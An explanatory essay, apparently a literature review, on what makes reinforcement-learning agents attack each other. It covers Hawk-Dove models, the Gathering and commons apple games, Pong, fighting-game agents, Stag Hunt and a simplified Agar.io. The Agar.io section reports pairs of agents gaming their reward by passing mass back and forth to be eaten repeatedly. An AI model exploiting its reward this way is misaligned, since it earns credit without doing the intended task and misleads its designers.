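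McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, found the second effect in people. They paired 72 students, who could split a prize of 100 points or fight over it by a computerized coin toss. In each round of a peaceful game, both players spent 30 points on arms and ended up with 20. A fight destroyed 30 points of the prize in the first round. In every later round, the winner received the full 100 points and spent nothing on arms, while the loser received nothing.

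If the game was certain to end after one round, splitting earned 20 and fighting earned 5 on average. If it had a 75% chance of continuing after each round, splitting earned 80 and fighting earned 155. The students chose to fight 27% of the time in the one-round game, 63% when the chance of continuing was 50%, and 66% when it was 75%.

Part of the reason is that a living opponent in Fanti's low game is dangerous and takes healing items. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the corresponding burden is spending on arms. A longer future favors fighting in that model because the winner no longer has to pay for arms. If arms cost nothing, fighting would never be worthwhile. Similarly, looking further ahead should make little difference in Fanti's game when items are plentiful and the opponent never attacks.

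### What the calculation leaves out

During training, agents choose their actions partly at random, so one may die by accident. If each step carries a 1% chance that an accidental death ends the episode, endless survival is worth about 50 instead of 100. Under the high setting, an agent that is sure to win should then kill at once. As the policies become less random, the value of waiting rises again, so the same rewards can favor different behavior early and late in training.

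Agents that explore too little can also stay peaceful when attacking would earn them more reward. Geng and colleagues studied a game, played only once, in which refusing to help is always better for the player. Some learners kept helping because they had tried refusing too rarely to estimate its value correctly. When the benefit of help was four times what the helper gave up, this could happen if fewer than half of the actions were random, and it disappeared with more exploration. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that cooperation collapsed as exploration increased, in agents that shared a network and learned by estimating the value of each action. Fanti used a different learning method, so the medium agents may not have the same weakness. But the evidence that peace earns them more reward would be stronger if they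 stayed peaceful in a run with more random actions.

The formulas also assume that the value of the agent's future is known, but in training the second network has to estimate it. Under medium and high, underestimating the value of a long life makes a kill seem more valuable than it is.

p is also not fixed, because agents get better at fighting only by fighting. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a related problem in which a severe collision penalty can correctly teach a poor driver not to drive, and the agent then gets stuck standing still. With a penalty of 100 for dying, Fanti's high agents could have stopped fighting for a similar reason.

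Finally, both agents share one network. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) shows that, on average, an update to a shared policy has the same effect as picking one agent at random and improving its own reward while the others keep the current policy. The network therefore does not learn whatever is best for the pair, and greed and fear work much as they would if each agent had its own network.

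### Hawks and doves

Biologists have asked much the same question about animals. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals with dangerous weapons so rarely use them on their own species. They looked for a strategy that is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once most of a population follows it, no rare alternative does better.

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) sets out the simplest version of this problem, now known as Hawk-Dove. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by C. A dove only threatens, and retreats if the other animal attacks.

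| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, hawks and doves do equally well when

h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2

which gives h = V/C. With a prize of 60 and an injury cost of 100, the stable share of hawks is 60%. The same result can come from identical animals that each fight 60% of the time. If V is greater than C, everyone fights.

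The model fits Fanti's game best near the end of a low episode, when the safe zone has space for only one agent. Suppose the agent that gets the space lives 50 more steps, worth 39.5, and an agent that gives way lives 20 more, worth 18.2. The prize, V, is the difference, 21.3. An agent that fights and loses also loses the 18.2 it could have had by giving way, so C is 18.2. Since V is greater than C, both should fight. If an agent that gives way could live 40 more steps, worth 33.1, V would fall to 6.4, C would rise to 33.1, and the stable share of fighters would be about 19%.

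In this example, C is the value of the life that the loser gives up. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) likewise identifies the value of the prize relative to that of the future as an important influence on whether animals fight to the death. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, describe the extreme case, in which a contestant has no future outside the contest and so nothing to lose. They also note that Hawk-Dove models usually ignore the possibility that both fighters die. That possibility matters in a shrinking zone, where a badly hurt winner may not live long enough to benefit from the space.

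The hawk-dove model fits much worse earlier in the episode. Two doves have to share one prize, whereas two peaceful agents in Fanti's room each collect the full survival reward. A dove can always retreat unhurt, but an agent with clumsy controls may not get away. Under the medium and high settings, winning a fight ends the game, so the winner can't benefit afterward from what it won.

Hawk-Dove also treats V and C as fixed. Grafen objects that both depend on how the rest of the population fights, because an animal that wins a territory keeps it longer where others respect ownership. Similarly, a long life is worth 87 to Fanti's agents among peaceful opponents and far less among violent ones, so they lose less by dying as violence spreads. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* extends the model by letting fighters evolve in strength as well as strategy, which changes both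 their chances of winning and how much they lose when defeated.

Maynard Smith and Price's simulation was richer than Hawk-Dove, with five strategies. The stable one was the Retaliator, which fights harmlessly unless its opponent fights dangerously, and then strikes back. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator averaged 29 points per contest and a hawk averaged −18.1. Fanti's agents could hardly have learned this strategy, since they cannot see who struck them and do not remember the previous step. Without the threat of retaliation, an agent risks little by attacking a peaceful opponent, and in the low condition nothing else discourages it from doing so.

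Animals may also settle a contest by some visible difference between them. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that when an injury does more harm than the prize is worth, a rule such as "the first to arrive fights, the latecomer retreats" can be stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. Fanti's agents could have used health or identity number this way, because each can see the other's. Fanti reports no such rule, though one based on identity numbers would be hard to notice by watching.

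Kinship can also restrain animals from fighting. In Cronin and Monnin's model of ant queens competing for a colony, a queen gains something if a relative wins, so sisters who are equally good fighters should fight only if the risk of both dying is below one in seven, and clones should never fight. Fanti's agents are more alike than any sisters, since one network controls both, but in a free-for-all neither is rewarded for the other's success.

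## Do agents attack over scarce resources when killing earns nothing?

Agents in Fanti's low variant earned nothing for a kill, yet they struck almost every opponent they met. It is hard to say why, because opponents in that room are both dangerous and rivals for the healing items. In Gathering, the apple game of Leibo and colleagues, an agent that gets hit loses only time, so the apples are the only reason to attack.

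### Regrowth and removal

Gathering takes place on a grid. An agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, and at each step it moves, turns, fires its beam or stands still. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues varied how long an eaten apple takes to grow back and how long an agent stays out of the game after being hit twice.

The agents learned by Q-learning, which works differently from the policy-gradient methods described earlier. A network estimates the return that would follow each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves for exploration. After each step, the estimate Q shifts towards what actually happened:

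Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next situation and α the size of the shift. The "max" is the value of the best action a′ available next. Suppose the network's estimate for firing is 3.0, and the shot removes the rival. The shot earns no reward, but the best action in the empty field is worth 4.0, so the estimate for firing moves from 3.0 towards 0.99 × 4.0, or 3.96. The estimate rises because it includes the value of apples the agent can collect later.

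After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or when a hit removed an agent for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

Agents sometimes fired the beam at random while exploring, which kept the measured firing rate above zero. By the end of training, one action in ten was random and the beam was one of eight actions, so even an agent that never chose to fire would have fired about once every 80 steps during training. Comparing the rates across settings is therefore more informative than looking at the rate in any one of them.

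### What a rival's absence is worth

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows why both settings matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every four steps, because it has to walk between them, and two agents share the apples equally. Removing the rival takes ten steps of chasing and aiming, during which the attacker collects nothing. The table gives the attacker's net gain in apples, without discounting.

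| Apples growing per step | Each agent's intake, two present | Intake alone | Net gain, rival away 25 steps | Net gain, rival away 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +1.5 | +4 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.75 | +2 |

In the top row, more apples grow than the two agents can pick, so removing the rival gains the attacker nothing, however long the rival stays away, and wastes ten steps. In the second row, an attack gives a net gain only if the rival is gone for a long time. In the bottom row, the gain shrinks again because there are fewer apples to win, although the attacker still doubles its intake while it is alone.

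These gains come after the attack, so they depend on the game continuing. If the first removal ended the episode, as the first death does in Fanti's medium variant, the attacker would lose its own future apples, and every entry in the last two columns would be negative. In Fanti's low-reward variant, the survivor keeps playing, as in Gathering, but its rival never returns.

Such an indirect incentive can still be too weak to produce much fighting. *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes a game in which tribes of simulated animals compete for bricks. In an early version, the winner of a fight earned no reward, but the loser dropped its brick and could not act for 5, 20 or 50 seconds. The designer wanted enough combat for some animals to specialize in attack or defense, and achieved this by adding a reward of 1 for winning. The indirect incentive probably fell short partly because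 a stunned rival benefits the winner's whole tribe, while only the animal that fights risks losing.

### Measuring greed and fear

Whether Gathering is a social dilemma depends on its payoffs, which Leibo and colleagues estimated by playing trained policies against each other. They took peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They used the results to make a separate payoff table for each combination of regrowth and removal times.

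Some combinations produced no dilemma. Most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival has all the apples to itself for a while. Fear arises because a peaceful agent does worse against an attacker than an agent that fights back. Two attackers tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone in the field, while a peaceful agent facing an attacker gets none.

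The method may exaggerate the fear. The peaceful policies came from games with little shooting, so those agents had little practice at dodging. An agent that had learned to collect apples without attacking, while avoiding an aggressive rival, might lose much less. The two groups of policies were also trained under different conditions, so they may differ in ways other than aggression, such as how efficiently they search for apples.

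*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) avoids this second problem by training both kinds of policy in the same version of Gathering, where apples return after 40 steps and removed agents after 20. Only the reward differs. Selfish agents are rewarded only for the apples they eat, while cooperative agents also receive half a point for every apple the other agent eats. The experiment then mixes the two policies in varying proportions and plays the mixtures against each other. Against any partner, an agent collected more by being less cooperative, but the pair collected more in total when both were cooperative, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

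If fighting lowers the pair's combined reward, a program written to benefit the whole group should avoid it. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write such programs for a Gathering game with ten agents, all running the same code. After each test, the model received the average reward per agent and revised the program, three times in total. Models given only this average wrote elaborate combat rules that wasted actions. Models also given measures of equality, peace and how long the apples lasted wrote programs that divided the field into territories and never fired.

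The harvests were nearly equal, however. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ten agents together collected 4.58 apples per step when the model was given only the average and 4.59 when it was also given the other measures. A simple program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29. Not firing therefore contributes little to a good harvest when ten agents share a field, and most of the improvement must come from not chasing the same apples.

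### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents' patience while keeping the game the same. Agents with a higher discount factor (γ), which are more patient, attacked more often. The third row of the illustration above, where a removal lasts 50 steps, shows why. At γ = 0.99, the attacker gives up apples worth about 1.0 while aiming and later gains about 3.6. At γ = 0.9, it gives up about 0.7 and gains about 0.3, so the same attack loses more than it gains. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents stayed peaceful, as one would expect if a single agent cannot pick the apples as fast as they grow.

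Far-sighted agents were more aggressive in Gathering, but the calculations for Fanti's high payments gave the opposite result, so far-sightedness does not make agents more aggressive in general.

A longer record of past steps made the agents attack less. Q-learning agents keep a record of recent steps and learn from random samples of it. Leibo and colleagues compared records of 100,000 and a million steps, or about 100 and 1,000 episodes. They suggest that extra experience with the rival helps an agent more with dodging than with aiming. But a longer record also contains more steps from when the rival behaved differently. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* warns that such outdated experience can confuse agents that learn side by side. Aiming might suffer more from it than apple-picking does, because aiming depends on predicting where the rival will go. The experiment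 doesn't show which explanation is right.

Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive at every level of scarcity, according to *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the work. In Wolfpack, a second game in the same study, two agents chase a prey and earn more if both are close when one of them catches it. Larger networks cooperated more in that game, so they don't simply learn to be more selfish.

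Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behavior is to learn. Picking apples hardly depends on the other agent, while hitting a moving rival requires tracking it and turning the beam at the right moment. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A larger network makes the harder behavior easier to learn in both games. A payoff table doesn't show this difference in difficulty because it lists what each policy earns once an agent has mastered it.

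Hitting a moving rival is hard to learn even with a long beam on a grid, which makes it more plausible that clumsy controls kept Fanti's agents from learning to hunt.

### When the apples can run out

In Gathering, apples always grow back, so agents cannot destroy the supply by eating too much. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) describes a commons game in which overeating can destroy it. An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance is 10% per step with more than four nearby and 1% with one or two. With none, the apple does not grow back until the next episode.

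A single hit removes an agent for 25 steps, and again neither the attacker nor the target receives a reward or penalty for it. The agents were independent Q-learners, as in Gathering. An agent training alone learned to leave enough apples for the supply to recover. Groups behaved differently, and their training went through three phases.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered, collected apples and gradually stopped using the beam. Apples were plentiful, so firing took time and brought no benefit. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the field. About 500 steps into an episode, no apples were left and none could grow. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random.

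At about episode 1,500, the agents began to fire again, at first only when very few apples were left and later when apples were less scarce too. Conflict kept rising, but so did the harvest, which eventually slightly exceeded its level before the collapse. The harvest rose because agents who have been hit can't eat, so fewer agents were eating at any moment and the apples had time to grow back.

A run without the beam supports this explanation. Its agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and they harvested much earlier in the episode than agents that could fire. The conflict therefore protected the supply, although no agent gained from protecting it for the others and each fired to get the next few apples for itself.

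Perolat and colleagues also asked whether an agent earns more by firing or by holding fire, given how many of the others fire. After 3,000 episodes, an agent with a firing policy earned more than one without, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to fire. But the group collected the most when seven of its members did not fire. Some conflict therefore helped the group, though the agents' own incentives led to more than was useful.

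Early in training, after 500 episodes, an agent earned less if one of the others stopped firing, even if the agent itself never fired, because its neighbors' conflicts had been keeping competitors away from its apples. Later in training, when more than five agents were peaceful, adding another meant that agents that fired earned more, because they had another harmless target. The other peaceful agents earned less because they had another competitor.

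In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a working beam. It learned to drive the others out of a small part of the map and harvested there without exhausting the apples, while the other eleven mostly stripped the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent a beam again and added walls. Where each region had a single entrance, the harvest became much more unequal, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could keep most of the apples there. This looks more like defending a territory than hunting, since the attacker stays near its food and fires at agents that approach.

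The recovery in the third phase may depend on details of the game. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten independent Q-learners in a newer version of the commons game. Averaged over ten runs, the harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50, and the average time at which agents picked their apples fell from about step 480 to step 260. Wu describes no recovery, although training continued past 5,000 episodes. The agents saw only five squares in each direction, compared with 20 squares ahead in the original, so they would have had fewer rivals in view to fire at. Wu did not test whether the smaller view prevented a recovery.

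Wu's other agents show that a group can preserve its apples without more fighting. These agents were also rewarded or penalized according to their reputation. They lost reputation, for example, by taking one of the last two apples in another agent's view or by firing at an agent in good standing. Their harvests rose above 110 apples per agent, and they spent less time out of the game than agents without reputations. The reputation rules discourage both overharvesting and shooting, so it is unclear how much the reduced fighting contributed to the harvest.

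Agents can still attack one another when firing the beam loses them points. In the version of the game used in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), an agent loses 1 point for firing and 50 for being hit. Some of the agents had an added penalty for earning less than the others, which gives an agent a reason to shoot whoever is ahead. One such group either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Its seven agents finished with a combined score of −1,935, equal to the points lost in about 38 hits. Agents with a weaker penalty for being behind kept harvesting. An attack in this game can thus benefit the attacker without gaining it any apples, because it narrows a gap that the reward penalizes.

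### Attack without any reward

All the agents so far learned from some reward, even if only for apples. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, removed rewards and let policies evolve. Each agent has its own small neural network, which doesn't change during its life. An agent that has gathered enough resources can produce a child, whose network is a copy of its parent's with small random changes. A tendency to attack becomes more common if the agents that have it leave more surviving descendants.

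Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to strike in similar situations after a good strike, whereas evolution spreads a useful habit only through the success of whole lives. Evolution also has no discount factor, so it can favor a habit of killing that helps an agent's offspring long afterwards. In reinforcement learning with γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

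In this world, agents need water, energy and a material called biomass, which they also use to make children. An attack hits every agent in the three-by-three square of cells in front of the attacker. When an agent dies, it drops everything it was carrying, and the killer can eat it. The kill itself earns no reward, but it can supply the attacker with biomass for its next child. This gives agents a stronger incentive to attack than in Gathering, where a removed rival leaves nothing behind.

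The agents did evolve to attack one another. On a map of 512 by 512 cells, agents that could see their surroundings used about 1.5% of their actions to attack and killed about 0.75 agents per attack. Agents without vision attacked three times as often but killed only about 0.38 agents per attack. Multiplying these averages gives roughly one kill per 90 steps of life for agents with vision and one per 60 for those without, so the agents with vision killed less often even though their attacks were more accurate.

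Bejjani and colleagues describe the accurate attacks as predation, but it is less certain that the agents went looking for their victims. Agents with vision moved in about 26% of their actions, compared with 42% for those without, which hardly suggests long pursuits. They could see only three cells in each direction, so they may mostly have attacked agents that came close. The high kill rates among some agents without vision are hard to interpret because those agents tended to gather in dense clusters, where almost any attack would hit another agent.

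The clearest evidence about incentives comes from varying how much damage an attack does. An agent has at most 10 health points, and in the main experiments an attack took all 10. Bejjani and colleagues compared this with attacks that took 5 or 2.5, running each version four times on a smaller map. Halving the damage from 10 to 5 considerably reduced both attacks per agent and kills per attack. The population grew, and the agents spent more of their time moving and eating. Halving the damage again had little further effect.

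The drop in attacks means that selection favored attacking less, whereas a weaker weapon would reduce kills per attack even if the agents behaved as before. At 10 points of damage, one strike kills any agent. At 5, a healthy adult survives the first strike and can move away, so the attacker has spent energy and gained no food. Newborns start with 5 points, so one strike could still kill them. There was probably little attacking left to discourage by the time the damage fell to 2.5.

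In another set of runs, newborns were weaker, starting with 1 health point instead of 5 and healing at half the rate. However, agents attacked less often than before, and their kills per attack hardly changed. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that agents born so weak had to spend their early lives feeding.

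## Does aggression rise in step with the reward for it?

Aggression follows the reward for it only loosely. When researchers change a reward but not the rules of the game, agents often behave the same way over a wide range of rewards and then change within a narrow one. Sometimes they even attack more after attacking has become less rewarding. We can't tell from Fanti's three levels which of these happens, because the ending condition and the death penalty changed along with the kill reward, but other experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time.

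### Rivalry in Pong

The simplest of these experiments uses Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles and score when the other misses. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, always gave −1 to the player that missed. The scorer received a reward ρ, which they set to nine values from +1 to −1. The game is zero-sum at ρ = 1. When ρ = −1, both players receive −1 whenever either misses, so both do best by keeping the ball in play.

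The Pong experiment measures rivalry and can show how the effort to beat an opponent changes with the reward for beating it. It doesn't measure attack, because a paddle can't injure its opponent or remove it from the game, and the two players can't avoid each other.

Two Q-learning networks, one for each paddle, trained for 12.5 million steps at each value of ρ and then played ten games. After each point, the player that scored must press a button to put the ball back into play. If it never chooses to, one of its occasional random actions will restart the game after a little over 400 frames on average. A wait of about 400 frames therefore means the agents have stopped restarting the game by choice.

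| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Cutting the reward for scoring from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed rally length, and the agents still restarted the game quickly. Most of the change in restarting came between rewards of 0.5 and 0. The agents chose to restart at least some of the time at every reward above zero, but stalled at zero and below.

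Hits per point stayed between four and eight as the reward for scoring, ρ, fell to −0.5, then jumped to 410 at −0.75. The agents kept the ball in play almost indefinitely by moving both paddles to the top edge and hitting the ball straight across. At the edge, a random move can push a paddle in only one direction, so it does less harm. The agents found this position in some rallies but not others, which is why the standard deviation at −0.75 (535 hits) is larger than the average. These agents stopped starting new contests once scoring earned nothing, but they learned to cooperate well only when the penalty for scoring was nearly as large as the penalty for missing.

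A small calculation suggests that the agents should have stopped restarting much sooner. If the player that restarts wins the point with probability q, restarting is worth

qρ − (1 − q)

while waiting is worth nothing. For two equal players, q is 0.5 and the value is (ρ − 1)/2, which is negative for every ρ below 1. At ρ = 0.5, a player would have to win two thirds of the points it starts to break even. The agents probably kept restarting because they overestimated their prospects. At ρ = 1, where equal players should expect about zero, Tampuu and colleagues found that both networks predicted a return of around 0.5 in most situations. Overestimation is a known bias of Q-learning, and they expect that more accurate estimates would produce cooperation at higher values of ρ. At ρ = 0 or below, no point can earn a positive reward, so even an overoptimistic learner has little reason to start one.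 The position of the threshold thus depends on the learning method as well as on the reward.

The averages come from ten games played by the trained agents, not from repeated training runs. A single odd value, such as the many wall bounces at ρ = 0.25, could be due to chance.

### Three styles of fighter

Blade & Soul is a commercial online game with duels in which each fighter tries to reduce the other's health to zero within three minutes. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained three agents for these duels. Each agent received 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus rewards for changes in the difference between its health and its opponent's. The researchers varied three other settings to make the agents fight in different styles.

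| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per time step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own against enemy health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average match length (seconds) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 179.9 |

The match lengths follow the intended order, but the game stops each match after 180 seconds, and the defensive agent nearly always reached that limit. An even more timid agent would have got the same result. Skill doesn't explain the differences, because all three agents won between 59.5% and 63.8% of 1,000 matches against a common opponent.

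The aggressive and balanced agents' rewards weighted health in the same way, so any effect of the rewards on the difference between them must come from the time and distance penalties. The aggressive agent's time penalty was twice as large and its distance penalty ten times as large, yet its matches were only 27% shorter. The defensive agent's matches were nearly twice as long as the balanced agent's, but the health weighting and both penalties all differed, so we can't tell which one mattered.

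The health weights could well have produced a threshold. With weights of 5:5, an exchange in which both fighters lose the same amount of health gives a net reward of zero. With 6:4, the same exchange is a net loss, and to break even an agent has to deal one and a half times as much damage as it takes. An agent facing an equal should then avoid ordinary exchanges, and the defensive agent received no time penalty for doing so. Training a fourth agent with weights of 6:4 and the balanced agent's penalties would show how much of the defensive agent's caution came from the weights.

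Equal weights don't guarantee fighting either. The rewards in *TABX* also weigh both sides' health equally, yet its agents often avoided combat. *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames* reports a similar effect in a wargame, where rewards that made agents averse to losses or penalized them for acting led to passive play and many timeouts. Rewards that followed the game's own rules instead produced steady improvement over about 50 generations of self-play.

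Blade & Soul is a duel, so an agent can't do well by never attacking its opponent, as it might in a survival game. The three fighters all have to beat their opponent, and they differ in how soon and how persistently they attack. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether a larger reward would make a peaceful agent start attacking.

The benefit of aggression depended on the opponent. The aggressive agent won slightly less often than the balanced and defensive agents against the computer opponent that all three faced, but it won 11 of 12 matches against professional players. Against professionals, the balanced agent won 5 of 12 and the defensive one 5 of 10. Interviews after the first matches suggested that people often need a pause between exchanges, and the aggressive agent never gave them one.

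In another comparison, Oh and colleagues trained each style either against its own past versions or against past versions of all three. Training against varied opponents raised the defensive agent's success rate against unfamiliar fighters from 56.5% to 75.3%, but the aggressive agent's rate barely changed, from 64.7% to 64.8%. Their explanation is that an aggressive agent has much the same experience against everyone, because any opponent it charges has to fight back. Since one agent can start a fight alone but peace requires both, peace is harder for learning agents to reach, even under rewards that favor it.

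### How fear can crowd out peace

Stag Hunt shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives each hunter a payoff of a if both choose the stag and d if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose the hare gets b and the one who chose the stag gets c, where a > b ≥ d > c. Choosing the stag corresponds to holding fire and choosing the hare to attacking, because the hare protects a hunter from being left alone with the stag but prevents both from getting the best outcome. Both choosing the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the hare.

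Suppose a = 4, b = 3, c = −100 and d = 1, and let q be the probability that the partner chooses the stag. The expected payoffs are

stag: 4q − 100(1 − q)

hare: 3q + 1(1 − q)

Choosing the stag is better only if 102q > 101, so q, the probability that the partner chooses the stag, must be above about 0.990. A policy-gradient learner becomes more likely to choose the stag only while its partner is above that level. If both learners start with a random probability between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one starts above 0.990 is 1 − 0.990², or about 2%. Otherwise, both drift towards the hare from the first update. The chance of reaching the cooperative outcome is therefore at most about 2%, and it may be lower because one learner starting above 0.990 may not be enough.

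The general theorem sets ε = (a − b)/(d − c), for ε between 0 and 1, and gives the upper limit

(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²)

In the example, ε is 1/101. The next table applies the formula to the four values of c that Tang and colleagues tested, with the other payoffs unchanged.

| Payoff for being let down (c) | Partner must cooperate more than | Chance of cooperation at most |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 86% of the time | 27% |
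| −20 | 95% | 9% |
| −50 | 98% | 4% |
| −100 | 99% | 2% |

They also ran PPO ten times on each version. The agents rarely ended up hunting the stag, and did so less often at lower values of c.

The payoffs for choosing the hare stay the same from row to row, and only the loss from trusting a partner that doesn't cooperate changes. If agents attack out of fear, raising the penalty for dying to discourage fights may therefore cause more of them. This could apply to Fanti's penalty for dying, although the rewards in that game also gave agents a reason to attack out of greed.

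The theorem assumes that learners are equally likely to start anywhere between full cooperation and none. Agents in a more complex game may start much closer to full cooperation, because an untrained agent rarely hits anyone. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, for example, agents first learned not to use their beams and began fighting only after food had run short. The 2% figure is a warning about one kind of starting point and can't be used to predict what happens in other games.

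Training agents under different payoffs first can lead them to the other equilibrium. Tang and colleagues had two agents play ten rounds of Stag Hunt with c = −50. Agents trained on these payoffs always chose the hare and had a combined score of 20. Other agents trained on a version that paid 4 for catching the stag together and nothing for anything else. In the original game, they scored about 75 out of a possible 80. They needed no further training because cooperating was already an equilibrium there. The final game's rewards alone are therefore not enough to predict which pair will cooperate.

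### Changing the price of an attack in Agar.io

Tang and colleagues also varied rewards in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control round cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents share the arena with five scripted cells that run away. The agents catch these cells more easily if they surround them together, but hunting together is risky for the smaller agent because its partner can eat it. A cell can eat another only if it is at least 1.2 times as large.

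An agent earns reward equal to the mass it eats. In one version of the game, it also loses reward equal to the mass that others eat from it, while in the other, losing mass carries no penalty. The experiment varied two settings within each version. The bonus sets how much of the usual reward an agent gets for eating the other learning agent. Sharing sets how far the two agents' rewards are pooled, from each keeping its own to both getting the average.

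The fourth column below, calculated from the other settings, gives the attacker's immediate reward for each unit of mass it eats from the other agent. The last two columns are averages over three training runs, which Tang and colleagues tested over 1,000 episodes. A joint hunt means catching a scripted cell while the other agent is close by.

| Losing mass | Bonus | Sharing | Attacker's gain | Attacks per episode | Joint hunts per episode |
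|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs reward | 1 | None | +1 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Costs reward | 1 | Half | +0.5 | 0.46 | 1.72 |
| Costs reward | 1 | Full | 0 | 0.53 | 2.20 |
| Costs reward | 0.5 | Full | −0.25 | 0.15 | 2.34 |
| Free | 1 | None | +1 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Free | 0 | None | 0 | 0.52 | 1.60 |
| Free | 1 | Full | +0.5 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Free | 0.5 | Full | +0.25 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Free | 0 | Full | 0 | 0.35 | 2.33 |

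In the version where agents lose reward when they lose mass, attacks rose from 0.29 to 0.53 per episode as sharing reduced the attacker's gain from 1 to 0. The course of training helps explain this increase. Without sharing, the agents first learned to hunt, sometimes together. Then one happened to eat the other and got a large reward, and the agents became aggressive. Because each was now a danger to the other, they ended up keeping apart and hunting alone, which left few chances to attack. With sharing, they stayed close and hunted together about four times as often, so they had many more opportunities to eat each other.

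A large kill reward in a survival game might likewise keep the number of kills low by teaching agents to avoid each other.

A much smaller change had a stronger effect once the agents were already spending time together. With full sharing, halving the bonus lowered the attacker's gain from 0 to −0.25. Attacks fell by about 70%, while joint hunts stayed roughly as common. As in Pong, behavior changed sharply near the point where the act began to reduce the agent's own reward.

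In the version where agents lose mass without penalty, the effect of entirely removing the bonus for eating the other agent depended on whether the agents shared rewards. With full sharing, attacks fell from 0.55 to 0.35 per episode, even though joint hunts became much more common. Without sharing, attacks rose from 0.41 to 0.52, but the agents also hunted together far more often and so had more opportunities to attack. Agents that kept their own rewards evidently did not need a direct reward for eating each other to attack at this level.

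"Attack" is also a misleading word for many of the events in the lower half of the table, because the count includes every case in which one learning agent eats part or all of the other, even if the other cooperates. With full sharing and the full bonus, the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner until its partner came to eat it. With half the bonus, some pairs took turns splitting off pieces of themselves for the other to eat. Eating earned a reward and being eaten carried no penalty, so these pairs gained new reward each time they passed the same mass back and forth.

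The order of training affected aggression at least as much as the final reward did. When losing mass carried no penalty, agents that trained from the start with the full bonus and no sharing attacked 0.41 times per episode and collected a reward of 3.6. Other agents trained first without the bonus, then continued under the same reward as the first group. They attacked 0.90 times per episode and collected 8.9, because they had learned to hunt together and then feed each other. Changing the order of training therefore more than doubled the number of attacks, a larger effect than any tested change in the reward itself had in that version of the game.

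### Aggression as a stage of learning

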